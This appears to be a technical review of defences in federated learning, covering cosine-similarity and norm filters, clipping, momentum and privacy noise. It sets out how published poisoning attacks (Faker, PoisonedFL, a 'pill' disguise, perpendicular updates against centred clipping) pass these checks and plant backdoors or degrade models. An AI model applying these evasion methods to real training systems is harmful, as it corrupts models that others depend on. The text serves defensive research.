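Suppose a server rejects updates whose cosine similarity to the reference vector falls below a threshold. Honest cosines average 0.30 and malicious ones 0.10. Both are normally distributed, and the malicious ones have a standard deviation of 0.05.

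| Standard deviation of honest cosines | Threshold | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.3% | 50% |

When the spread among honest updates doubles, the original threshold rejects one honest update in six. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 brings the false alarm rate back to 2.3% but admits half of the malicious updates. Even that half is an optimistic estimate, because an attacker who knows the threshold will craft updates that score just above it.

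Likewise, if honest updates lie twice as far from the reference, the distance limit has to double, and a malicious update can then lie twice as far away without being rejected.

False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. If one client in a round of 1,000 is hostile, a server with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% rejects about 23 honest clients to catch at most one attacker. If the errors are random, each honest client loses about one update in 44, but the server may reject clients with unusual data in every round.

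In *FLAegis*, Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) measured how often their defence discards honest clients. The defence converts each client's model weights into a string of symbols, compares the strings by cosine similarity and looks for clusters. If it finds more than one cluster, it splits the clients into two groups and discards the smaller. In tests with 50 clients and non-IID handwritten characters, it discarded 18–24% of honest clients when there were no attackers.

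Filtering followed by plain averaging reduced accuracy only slightly, from 84.5% without a defence to 83.6–84.4%, presumably because the remaining clients had data similar to that of the discarded ones. Average accuracy can still hide a larger loss for clients with rare data.

When 10% of clients used min-max, an attack that stays within the spread of ordinary updates, the defence classified 73% of clients correctly, compared with the 90% it would have scored by accepting every client. When 20% of clients were malicious, it classified 97% correctly, because the attackers then formed a group dense enough for the clustering to find.

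### Non-IID data

Wang, Hu and Zou tested several defences without an attack. They divided the MNIST images among 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and varied how many of the ten digits each client held. The table gives the error rates, compared with 0.90 for random guessing.

| Aggregation rule | Ten digits per client | Five | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
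| Length limits | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| FLTrust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| FLAME | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Krum is affected most because it keeps a single client's model, and a model that recognises only two of the ten digits has an error of about 0.80 at best. With two digits per client, Krum's error was 0.90 under every attack tested, but it was almost as high without an attack. An error measured under attack therefore shows little about the attack's effect unless it is compared with the attack-free baseline.

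FLTrust did better than plain averaging on the least evenly spread data, perhaps because its 100 trusted examples came from all ten digits. Part of the difference may be chance. On evenly spread data, FLTrust's error was lower under two of the attacks (0.04) than with no attack (0.07), so differences of a few hundredths are not reliable.

A low baseline error on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low one on another. With two classes per client, the cosine-based defence ShieldFL had an error of 0.16 on digits. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images, divided the same way, its error without an attack was 0.90, compared with 0.20 for plain averaging.

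The training method also affects how much the directions of honest updates vary. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that honest updates pointed in almost the same direction under federated averaging with IID data, and less so with non-IID data. When clients sent single gradients instead, the cosines varied widely and many were negative, even with IID data. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, however, single gradients were more alike than federated averaging updates, possibly because clients computed each gradient on all their data, which removes the noise of small batches. A cosine threshold that suits one system may therefore reject most honest clients in another.

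Cosine similarity can also separate groups of honest clients who disagree. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, give the example of people who rate faces for attractiveness, where half like glasses and half don't. No single model can satisfy both groups, and their updates end up pointing in opposite directions. If one group is smaller, it looks to the server just like a group of attackers.

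Sattler and colleagues respond by training a separate model for each group. In a test with CIFAR10 photographs, they divided 20 clients into four groups that used different labels for the same classes. Separate models reached almost 60% accuracy, compared with about 20% for one shared model. Separation also prevents attackers from affecting the other groups' models, if their updates differ enough to reveal them. However, groups no longer learn from each other, which is a drawback when their data differ but a single model could have fitted them all.

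Clipping causes a different problem when honest clients disagree, because it can distort their average. Suppose one honest client's update moves a parameter by 3 and another's moves it by −4. The average is −0.5, which is the right step. If the server clips each update to a bound of 2, it averages 2 and −2, and the parameter does not change. *EPISODE* (2023) uses a similar example to show that clipping during local training can stall learning on non-IID data, and the arithmetic is the same when a server clips the updates.

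### Late training

*Secure-CHG* claims that late in training, the sign of the cosine is as likely to be positive as negative. This claim depends on the assumptions that every client's update shrinks towards zero and that honest updates become random vectors with an average of zero. *Secure-CHG* extends the argument to checks on length and distance.

Shrinking alone would not have this effect, because it leaves cosines unchanged. Krum would also rank the clients as before, because all the distances shrink by the same factor. A fixed length limit becomes too loose, since a bound of 3 allows malicious updates 100 times as long as honest updates of length 0.03. But a bound tied to the median length shrinks along with the updates.

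Cosine similarity fails only if the part that honest updates share shrinks faster than their individual parts. For example, in a model with a million parameters, each honest update might consist of a shared part and a random individual part with an L2 norm of 3. The server compares each update with the mean of 100 other honest updates.

| Length of the shared part | Typical cosine with the mean | Honest updates with a negative cosine |
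|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Almost none |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 46% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

An honest update's cosine stays positive even when the part it shares with other honest updates shrinks tenfold, although any fixed threshold such as 0.1 would already reject nearly every client. In small models, a smaller drop is enough to make the sign random. With 10,000 parameters, about 15% of honest updates would have a negative cosine when the shared part is 0.1. The sign should not become random in *Secure-CHG*'s own filter, because its mean includes the client being inspected.

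Honest clients' updates do not always shrink during training. Sattler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two clients for 1,000 rounds. When one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, both clients' updates shrank. When the clients used conflicting labels, the mean update still shrank to zero, but the longest individual update stopped shrinking and grew. In a separate test with 20 clients in four groups, cosine similarity separated the groups better as training went on, and separated them correctly after about ten rounds.

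Those clients had swapped labels, as a label-flipping attacker would. Late training can therefore make such an attacker easier to find, as long as it trains normally on its false labels. *Secure-CHG* assumes a more careful attacker that keeps its update as short as the honest ones and imitates their randomness.

Its main experiment shows defences performing badly late in training. Two of ten clients labelled dogs as cats. Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, the mean attack success rate was 47% with plain averaging, 42% with Multi-Krum and 51% with FLTrust. However, the evidence for the cause is two-dimensional plots of the updates rather than measured lengths or cosines. The model's accuracy was only about 60%, so it is unclear whether training had converged in the sense the argument requires.

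*Secure-CHG* reduced the attack success rate to 19%. Once the shared model's loss stops falling quickly, it switches from the cosine filter to scoring clients by their last-layer gradient multiplied by their training loss. An attacker's loss should stay high because its false labels conflict with what the model has learned. But clients report this loss themselves, so an attacker could report a low one, and an honest client with difficult data would report a high one. Using this score from the start, without the cosine filter, gave an attack success rate of 67%, higher than with no defence.

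### Privacy noise

The random noise that clients in some systems add for privacy can be small in each parameter and still dominate the whole update. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter and a million parameters, the length of the noise is

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

Suppose two clients compute the same update, of length 1, and add independent noise. The two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the update, so the dot product stays at about 1, while each squared length grows from 1 to about 101. The cosine falls from 1 to

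1/101 ≈ 0.0099

Chance alone produces cosines of about 0.001 in a model of this size, so the server can still tell that these two updates agree, but it loses finer distinctions. For updates of length 1, clean cosines of 0.32 and 0.20 become 0.0032 and 0.0020, a gap hardly larger than the chance variation.

Noise also weakens length checks. A noisy honest update has a length of 10.05. A limit 20% higher, at 12.06, would accept an update whose length was 6.7 before noise was added. An attacker can also leave out the noise and use the full permitted length for a harmful change, an opening that the RING attack exploits.

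The shared model can still learn, because averaging cancels most of the noise. With 1,000 clients, the noise in the mean has a length of about 0.32, compared with 1 for the component their updates have in common. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* mentions this noise reduction as an advantage of rounds with many clients.

The server could measure direction better by comparing each noisy update with a clean reference instead of another noisy update, because only one of the two lengths would then contain noise. Clean cosines of 0.32 and 0.20 would become about 0.032 and 0.020, with the same chance variation of 0.001, so the server could distinguish them again. The reference could come from trusted data or from the mean of many other clients' updates. This removes the problem caused by the noise, but not the spread caused by non-IID data. If the server adds the noise after aggregation,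 as in FLAME, the checks run on clean updates and the problem does not arise.

### What the remedies cost

*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) tested fixed clipping bounds with 15 clients and found that the best bound depended on both the attack and the spread of the data. With extremely uneven data, accuracy fell sharply at a bound of 2, and a bound of 20 worked better. The server cannot choose the right bound in advance because it cannot see the clients' data. An obvious remedy is to adjust the bound based on the updates it receives.

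Adaptive bounds help even without attackers. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, honest clients sometimes caused accuracy on handwritten characters to collapse suddenly while the L2 norm of the mean update spiked. This never happened with 10 clients per round but happened in 80% of runs with 800, because larger rounds were more likely to include clients whose data the current model fitted badly. Adaptive clipping prevented all of these collapses.

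Attackers can influence an adaptive threshold because the server calculates it from updates that include theirs. A threshold based on rank also rejects clients when nobody is attacking. For instance, the early filter in *Secure-CHG* removes roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of clients in each round.

Momentum, which averages a client's updates over several rounds, reduces the spread itself. If an honest update has a constant shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 3, averaging nine rounds shrinks the random part to 1 and raises the cosine with the shared direction from 0.32 to 0.71. But averaging does not remove the part that comes from a client's unusual data, because that part stays the same from round to round. Like KeTS, momentum requires clients to return regularly.

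Relying on a client's past behaviour can also lead the server to misjudge it. *Secure-CHG* averages trust scores instead of updates, keeping 90% of the old score each round. A client that behaves well and then turns hostile still has about half of its earlier trust after seven rounds, even if every new score is zero. *FLAegis* tested a harder case for such methods, in which a different random set of clients was hostile in each round. In those tests FedDMC, a defence that combines current and past verdicts, classified only 70–80% of clients correctly under most attacks.

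A third approach tries to recover honest outliers after clustering. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows a few clients to be honest. The defence works as follows:

1. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It sets a clustering radius from the distances between the known honest clients.
3. It finds the cluster that contains those clients, or the one closest to them, and discards other clusters but keeps isolated points for now.
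4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster.
5. The server clusters again. Isolated updates that the artificial points connect to the honest cluster stay in, and the rest go.

Without an attack, the method reached 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging, 73.5% for Krum and 62.1% for the median. With up to 60% of clients hostile, its accuracy stayed above 80% under all three attacks tested, because the known honest clients identify the right cluster even when it is the smaller one.

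Recovering outliers contributed little to this. In a news-recommendation test, removing the artificial points lowered performance by about 0.1 percentage points, while removing the projection lowered it by about 0.7. Recovery might matter more with more varied data. Krum's loss on CIFAR10 was modest, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues found a 40-point gap between Krum and plain averaging on non-IID data, which suggests that the honest updates in the CIFAR10 test were fairly alike.

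Choosing the radius involves the original trade-off again, because a larger radius keeps more honest outliers but also admits attackers close to them. Accuracy under attack fell as the radius grew, especially when 60% of clients were malicious. The method also requires knowing which clients are honest, an assumption comparable to FLTrust's reliance on trusted data.

The projection also creates a weakness, because the server uses only two directions to decide which clients to trust but then averages the full updates. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits this by staying close to honest updates in those two directions and putting the harmful change in the others. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy on digits fell to 94.7%, from about 98% under the other attacks. FLTrust, the next best defence in that test, reached 76.1%.

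## Why matching both signals leaves room to steer the model

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker hid its harmful change in directions the server did not inspect. Any server that relies on L2 norm and cosine similarity gives an attacker similar freedom, because these checks reduce an update with a million entries to two numbers.

### The accepted region

Suppose the server requires a norm of exactly 3.16 and a cosine of exactly 0.32 with a reference vector of length 1. Every update that passes has a part of length 1 parallel to the reference and a part of length 3 perpendicular to it, but the perpendicular part can point in any direction at right angles to the reference. Adding a limit on distance from the reference excludes nothing more, because the norm and cosine already determine that distance.

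The amount of freedom depends on the number of parameters. With two parameters, only two updates match both signals, and they are mirror images. Wang, Hu and Zou draw this case to show that two poisoned models can have the same norm, distance and cosine but point in different directions. With three parameters, the tips of the accepted updates form a circle around the reference. With a million, they form a sphere of 999,998 dimensions. A real server accepts a range of norms and cosines, so the region is larger.

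Two updates in this region can have very different effects on individual parameters. *Cronus* (2019), a paper on collaborative learning, describes an attack on Krum that puts the whole change into one parameter. If an honest update typically differs from the mean by 0.003 in each of a million parameters, its distance from the mean is 0.003 × √1,000,000 = 3. An attacker can copy the mean everywhere else and shift a single parameter by 3, a thousand times the usual difference, without being any farther from the mean than the honest update. The small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues instead spreads its change thinly over all the parameters. Distance alone does not distinguish the two attacks, though a check on each parameter can catch the concentrated one.

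### Matching every pairwise comparison

Comparing clients with one another restricts attackers further, but it still leaves them almost all of the directions. Take a round with 90 honest clients, 10 malicious ones and a million parameters. The reference and the honest updates together span at most 91 dimensions, so at least 999,909 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them. Now rotate the malicious updates within those remaining dimensions, turning all ten in the same way:

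- Each malicious update keeps its norm, because rotation does not change length.
- Its dot products with the reference and with every honest update stay the same, because the rotation affects only the part perpendicular to them.
- The dot products between malicious updates stay the same, because they all turn together.

Norms, distances and cosines depend only on these quantities, so they all stay the same. Krum would select the same client, and FLTrust would assign the same trust scores. FLAME compares whole models, so the rotation must also keep the shared model's weights fixed, which leaves one fewer dimension for the rotation. The argument holds even when the reference is the mean of all the updates, because the mean rotates with the malicious updates.

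The aggregate still changes, because the attackers' contribution points in a different direction while the honest clients' contribution stays the same. If s is the gradient of the model's score for some answer with respect to its parameters, a small change g to the model alters that score by about s·g. A rotation can turn the attackers' contribution from perpendicular to s to parallel with it. Two attacks can therefore look identical in every comparison even though only one raises the score.

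The argument does not cover checks on individual parameters, such as Manhattan distance or a coordinate-wise median, because rotation changes the entries. It is also exact for only one round, because the next round starts from a different model and the honest updates will differ too.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that already aim to satisfy pairwise limits. Min-Max keeps the malicious update's largest distance to any honest update within a limit, and Min-Sum does the same for the sum of the distances.

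Privacy noise can make malicious updates match honest ones on both distance and cosine similarity. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, when nobody added noise, attackers' updates clustered tightly and resembled one another more than they resembled honest updates. When everyone added noise, including the attackers, cosine similarities clustered near zero for every kind of pair (two attackers, two honest clients, or one of each), and the distances overlapped. When attackers left out the noise, their updates still closely resembled one another, which a defence could in principle detect.

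### How a small push adds up

Matching honest pairwise similarity does limit how far the attackers can steer the model. Suppose 100 clients have equal weight, and each honest update has a part of length 1 along the reference and an individual part of length 3. The individual parts are perpendicular to the reference and to one another, so any two honest updates have a cosine of 0.1. Ten malicious clients send updates with the same norm and the same cosine to the reference as honest updates.

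If all ten use the same perpendicular direction, they move the model 10 × 3/100 = 0.3 in that direction each round. But their updates are then identical, and their pairwise cosine similarity of 1 exposes them.

To lower their mutual cosines to 0.1, the attackers must make the perpendicular parts of their updates perpendicular to one another. Ten such parts add up to a vector of length 3√10 ≈ 9.5 instead of 30, so the push falls to 0.095. The attackers can still choose its direction by giving each update a component of 0.95 in that direction and making the rest of the perpendicular parts cancel out in the sum.

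With m attackers, matching the pairwise cosines reduces the push from 3m/100 to 3√m/100. Pairwise comparisons limit what an attacker gains from controlling more clients, since ten attackers push only about three times as hard as one.

A push of 0.095 is also smaller than the ordinary noise in a round. The individual parts of the 90 honest updates do not cancel completely, and they leave a random sideways movement of 3√90/100 = 0.28. But if this noise is independent from round to round, its total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while a push repeated in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

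| Rounds | Push, identical attackers | Push, pairwise cosines matched | Honest noise | Progress along the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 95 | 9.0 | 1,000 |

The push overtakes the total length of the noise after nine rounds and is more than three times as large after 100. If the noise is spread evenly over a million dimensions, only about 0.0003 per round falls along the attackers' chosen direction, so the push dominates in that direction from the start.

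Real noise is less evenly spread across directions. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) found that the differences between honest workers concentrate in a few "sharp" directions, where the loss has high curvature. The noise would be stronger than 0.0003 in those directions and weaker in most others.

The example assumes that the reference stays constant, that honest noise is independent from round to round, that the server uses plain averaging and that ten attackers take part in every round. These assumptions matter to different degrees:

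- A changing reference makes little difference in a large model. Even 100 different references take up at most 100 of the million dimensions, so the attackers can usually find a direction perpendicular to all of them.
- Non-IID data can make honest individual parts persist. If the same clients returned every round with exactly the same individual parts, these would add up to 28 after 100 rounds, three times the attackers' total.
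- Honest training may push back. If it undid 5% of the accumulated shift each round, the shift would level off at 0.095/0.05 = 1.9 instead of reaching 9.5.
- Attackers who take part in only one round out of 100 would contribute a single push of 0.095.

### Evidence that consistent attacks accumulate

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports that the small-shift attack's perturbations in successive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 on IID CIFAR10 data. The attack derives its perturbation from the spread of honest updates, which changes slowly, so the direction stays similar between rounds even though the attack does not aim for a fixed one.

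They then reversed the perturbation every other round, against a server using the trimmed mean. Each perturbation was as large as before, but the model now trained normally. Most of the attack's power therefore came from perturbations accumulating across rounds, at least against the trimmed mean.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found the same pattern in another attack, which tries to maximize the damage in each round separately. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds on MNIST digits, only about 10% of the entries in its updates changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated random vectors, and the model recovered.

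In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses a random set of signs at the start and keeps it throughout training. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about honest updates or the server's defence. They tested it with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, a tenth of whom took part in each round. The table compares its error rates on MNIST with those of an attack that sends new random vectors every round. Random guessing would give an error rate of about 90%.

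| Defence | No attack | New random vectors | Fixed signs (PoisonedFL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 2.7% | 90.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.6% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.8% | 88.6% |

The row for norm clipping gives the fairest comparison because clipping reduces both attacks' updates to the same length. Multi-Krum could reject the random vectors just for being enormously long. Even with clipping, consistency over time may not explain the whole difference. The fake clients in the random attack apparently drew separate vectors, so their updates also partly cancelled within each round, whereas PoisonedFL's clients all sent the same update.

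The damage also depended on how far the model moved. On a dataset of customer purchases, PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far from its starting point under clipping as any of the seven other attacks did, and the error rose from 8% to 71%. Under FLAME, PoisonedFL moved the model only 2.5 to 3 times as far as the other attacks did, and the error rose from 12% to 28%.

Identical updates are easy to recognise. Xie and colleagues built a detector that looks for clients whose updates are unusually close to others over several rounds, and it found the fake clients accurately. When each fake client added enough noise of its own, the detector failed and the model's error on CIFAR10 was still about 90%. As in the worked example, the attackers could make their updates less similar and still accumulate a harmful shift.

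### What a server gains from remembering earlier rounds

If attacks accumulate, a server that judges each round in isolation is at a disadvantage. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this disadvantage is unavoidable. Let δ be the share of hostile clients, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the minimum curvature of the loss. Any rule that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds can be left with an error of the order of

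δσ²/μ

however long training lasts.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and in every round most gradients are close to zero but a share δ of them equal σ/√δ. These large gradients might be honest and come from rare data, in which case the variance is about σ² and the true mean is σ√δ, or they might come from attackers, in which case the true mean is zero. The best value of the parameter differs between the two cases by σ√δ/μ. An error of x in the parameter raises the loss by μx²/2, so if the server picks the best value for the wrong case, the loss rises by δσ²/(2μ). If it picks the midpoint, the loss rises by a quarter of that in either case.

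Tracking which client sent each gradient can resolve the ambiguity, because large honest gradients come from different clients in different rounds, while the attackers' come from the same clients every time. If different clients are hostile in each round, this no longer works, and the limit applies to every rule, including those that use information from earlier rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore use momentum, so each client sends a running average of its gradients. Once nine rounds of averaging have shrunk the honest clients' individual parts to 1, attackers who keep a perpendicular part of 3 would stand out. If the attackers reduced that part to 1, their push would fall to about 0.03 per round, or 3.2 after 100 rounds, roughly the same as the accumulated honest noise. This calculation, like the researchers' proof that the method converges, assumes that honest clients differ only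 by random noise, not by lasting differences in their data.

They combine momentum with centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from the previous round's aggregate v. The new aggregate is

v + the average of (u − v) · min(1, τ/‖u − v‖)

over all the clients' updates u, where τ is the clipping radius. With n clients, each can move the aggregate away from v by at most τ/n. In tests on CIFAR10 with five hostile clients out of 25, centred clipping with momentum came very close to attack-free accuracy under the small-shift attack.

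### How perpendicular updates defeat centred clipping

Centred clipping limits an update's distance from the server's reference point, v, but not its angle. It shrinks updates that are equally far from v by the same factor, whatever their directions. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping did well against earlier attacks partly because those attacks started from the current honest mean. Since the server measures distance from v, the attacks used part of their permitted distance on the harmless gap between v and the honest mean.

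The attack starts from v and adds a perturbation at right angles to a vector close to v. Any change left after clipping is then entirely the attacker's. The attacker can infer v from successive shared models if it knows the server's learning rate. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the honest clients' data, which is a much stronger requirement.

They compared honest and poisoned updates with v on IID CIFAR10 data. The momentum setting is the weight that the running average gives to its previous value. The table shows average cosines.

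| Clipping radius | Momentum | Honest updates | Poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | None | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The poisoned updates were closer in angle to the reference than the honest updates were in every setting. They consist of the reference plus one perturbation, whereas honest updates also contain noise from fresh data. A minimum cosine threshold would therefore exclude the typical honest update before the poisoned ones.

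When five of the 25 clients were hostile and momentum was strongest, the attack reduced accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR10 and by 40% on CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler dataset, accuracy fell by 5% to 7%.

Momentum did not protect the model here, and it may have helped the attacker. It makes the reference change slowly, so perturbations perpendicular to it can stay aligned with each other for longer. The small-shift attack gained in the same way, with the cosine between its successive perturbations rising from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 at the strongest momentum setting.

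These results cover only how well the attack matches the reference. The attack might still fail a pairwise check, because all the hostile clients apply the same formula to the same information and so send the same update. As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues propose making the reference harder to predict.

### When a free direction does harm

Having many directions to choose from does not make all of them harmful. If the reference points in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, a small step at right angles to it leaves that loss almost unchanged. The loss rises only because of curvature. For a sideways step of length d in a direction with curvature h, the increase is about

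d²h/2

In the worked example, one push of 0.095 raises the loss by 0.0045h. After 100 rounds, the shift is 9.5 and the loss has risen by 45h, which is 10,000 times the increase for 100 times the distance. This is why accumulation matters so much for untargeted attacks. A backdoor may need much less distance because it depends on the loss for the attacker's chosen inputs, which can fall steeply in a direction where the average loss is flat.

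*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the loss is nearly flat in most directions and that gradients soon lie mostly in the few sharply curved ones. This might suggest that most free directions are useless to an attacker.

In later experiments, Dimlioglu and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with four workers and split each round's average step into a part along the ten sharpest directions and a remainder. Training stalled when they kept only the sharp part, but went almost as well as normal when they kept only the remainder. Movement in flatter directions therefore has a large effect on what a model learns over many rounds, even if a single small step does little.

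An attacker does not have to choose a direction carefully if they can move the model far enough along it. Xie and colleagues repeated PoisonedFL on CIFAR10 with six different random sets of signs. The error was between 88% and 90% under clipping and FLTrust, and between 81% and 87% under FLAME. But these attacks ran for thousands of rounds, and the attacker controlled a sixth of all clients. The choice of direction would matter more if the attacker had fewer clients or less time.

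An attacker who shifts the model along a sharp direction raises the loss quickly, but honest clients' gradients then move the model back. Along a flat direction, those gradients barely correct the shift, so it can build up, though it may have little effect on ordinary inputs.

Changing a model's weights along some directions has little effect on its answers for ordinary inputs but a considerable effect on its answers for unusual ones. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) studied a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters and found about 3,000 directions along which training had barely changed the weights. Changing the trained weights along these directions had virtually no effect on the model's answers for normal test digits. The effect was much larger for digits with inverted colours and for images of random noise, and for random noise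 it was about as large as in other directions.

Such directions could suit a backdoor, since changes along them would not show up in ordinary accuracy and honest training would not correct them. Belrose and Scherlis did not test this. Inverted digits and random noise are much further from the training data than a normal picture with a small trigger added, so a direction that affects the model's behavior on them may not affect its behavior on the triggered picture.

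## Published attacks that passed both checks

Four published attacks harmed the model with updates that passed checks on both length and direction. Faker and the "poison pill" lower the model's overall accuracy, while CHAMP and RING plant backdoors. Acceptance and harm have to be measured separately, because a server can accept every malicious update without the model losing any accuracy.

### Faker

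Wang, Hu and Zou designed the Faker attack for a client working alone. The client trains honestly, then multiplies different parts of its model by different positive factors. It chooses the factors to change the parameters as much as possible while keeping a good score on the server's similarity measure. The attacker needs to know which defence the server uses, but not the honest clients' data or models, because it uses its own honestly trained model in place of the server's reference.

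Multiplying a model's parameters by different positive factors can change the model considerably without changing its L2 norm. For example, scaling the parameters (3, 4) to (4.8, 1.4) keeps the norm at 5, and the cosine similarity between the two models is 0.8. Positive factors never flip a parameter's sign, so the cosine similarity between the original and altered models is always positive.

In the main tests, 20 of 100 clients were hostile and all clients took part in every round. The table compares Faker with two earlier attacks, LA and MB, which scale the whole model by a single factor. Each client held images of five of the ten MNIST digits. Each cell shows the share of rounds in which the hostile updates got through, followed by the model's error rate.

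| Defence | Error without attack | LA | MB | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.48 | 4%, 0.61 | 2%, 0.60 | 100%, 0.66 |
| Length limits | 0.11 | 94%, 0.11 | 89%, 0.11 | 100%, 0.18 |
| FLTrust | 0.09 | 100%, 0.08 | 100%, 0.06 | 100%, 0.90 |
| FLAME | 0.10 | 0%, 0.10 | 0%, 0.10 | 100%, 0.43 |
| DiverseFL | 0.09 | 0%, 0.10 | 0%, 0.10 | 100%, 0.66 |

DiverseFL uses both checks. It rejects a client's update if its cosine similarity with a trusted model is not positive, or if its L2 norm relative to that model's is abnormal. It stopped both earlier attacks but missed the Faker attack every time.

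FLTrust accepted all three attacks in every round, but only Faker did any damage. An update counts as accepted if its cosine similarity is positive, even if FLTrust then gives it very little weight. The length limits also accepted Faker every time, but the error rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

Faker's effect on FLTrust varies in ways that are hard to explain. On MNIST, FLTrust's error under Faker was 0.12 when each client held all ten digits, 0.90 with five digits and 0.34 with two. If greater differences between clients' data always made the attack more effective, the error would have been highest with two digits. With a different network and another uneven split of the digits, Faker raised FLTrust's error only from 0.03 to 0.07.

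Faker also had little effect on FLAME when CIFAR-10 photographs were spread evenly across clients, raising the error from 0.46 to 0.48. With five classes per client, the error reached 0.90, but LA and MB matched that. Against FLAME, Faker clearly outperformed the older attacks only on images of digits and clothing.

A single hostile client among 100 generally raised the error much less than 20 did. On MNIST, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.10 under FLTrust and from 0.09 to 0.13 under DiverseFL, and stayed at 0.10 under FLAME. The exception was ShieldFL, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.90. ShieldFL checks only cosine similarity, so the attacker could increase its model's norm.

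One malicious client in a group of five had more influence. On images of skin lesions, it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.78 when the defense limited the L2 norm of updates. Under FLTrust and FLAME, it raised the error from about 0.25 to about 0.35, roughly as much as the older attacks did.

Two further problems concern the similarity score itself. For FLTrust, Wang, Hu and Zou define the score of an altered model v, compared with the original w, as the cosine multiplied by ‖v‖/‖w‖. That simplifies to

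v·w / ‖w‖²

but the paper prints a formula equivalent to

v·w / ‖v‖²

Doubling every parameter gives a score of 2 under the paper's definition but 0.5 under its printed formula. The paper uses the printed formula to derive the best scaling factors, so the derivation does not optimise the quantity the paper defines. The measured error rates don't depend on the formula, since they come from the models that clients submitted.

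The other problem is that the score compares whole models. If a model has a norm of 100 and one of its layers has a norm of 10, multiplying that layer by 1.2 changes the model by a vector of length 2, twice the length of an honest update of length 1. The cosine between the original and modified models is still 0.9998, and their norms differ by 0.2%. Faker's perfect acceptance rate is therefore stronger evidence against checks on whole models than against checks on updates.

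### Poisoning with a pill

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) disguises existing attacks by confining the harmful change to a narrow subnetwork, the "pill", and filling most of the rest of the update with an estimate of the honest average. In the paper's Fashion-MNIST network, the pill has about 280 of some 140,000 weights.

The attacker aims for a complete update whose cosine similarity to the estimated average is at least as high as that of any honest update from the compromised clients. Its distance from that average should also be no greater than the largest distance among those honest updates. The attacker needs the compromised clients' data and updates, but doesn't need the other clients' updates or the server's rule.

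Guo and colleagues compared the disguised updates with honest ones on both measures. Under Multi-Krum, hostile clients' average distance scores stayed close to those of honest clients throughout training and sometimes coincided with them. Without the disguise, two of the attacks scored clearly higher or lower than honest clients. Under FLTrust, disguised updates were about as close in angle to the server's own update as honest ones were, or closer. Undisguised updates were often more than 90 degrees away, and FLTrust gives such updates no weight.

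This is the most direct evidence from the four attacks that malicious updates can match honest ones on both cosine similarity and L2 norm. However, as the attack damaged the model, honest updates grew more different from one another, which made their range easier to match.

The next table gives error rates on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data when 20% of the 30 clients are malicious. Each cell lists the rate for the original attack, then the rate for the disguised version.

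| Underlying attack | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None* | *0.48* | *0.50* | *0.49* |
| Sign-flipping | 0.47, 0.88 | 0.58, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.70 |
| Trim attack | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.48, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.54 |
| Krum attack | 0.54, 0.89 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| Min-Max | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.81 |

The disguise weakens the attack when there is no defence. On Fashion-MNIST with plain averaging, undisguised sign-flipping gave an error of 0.94, while the disguised version gave 0.67.

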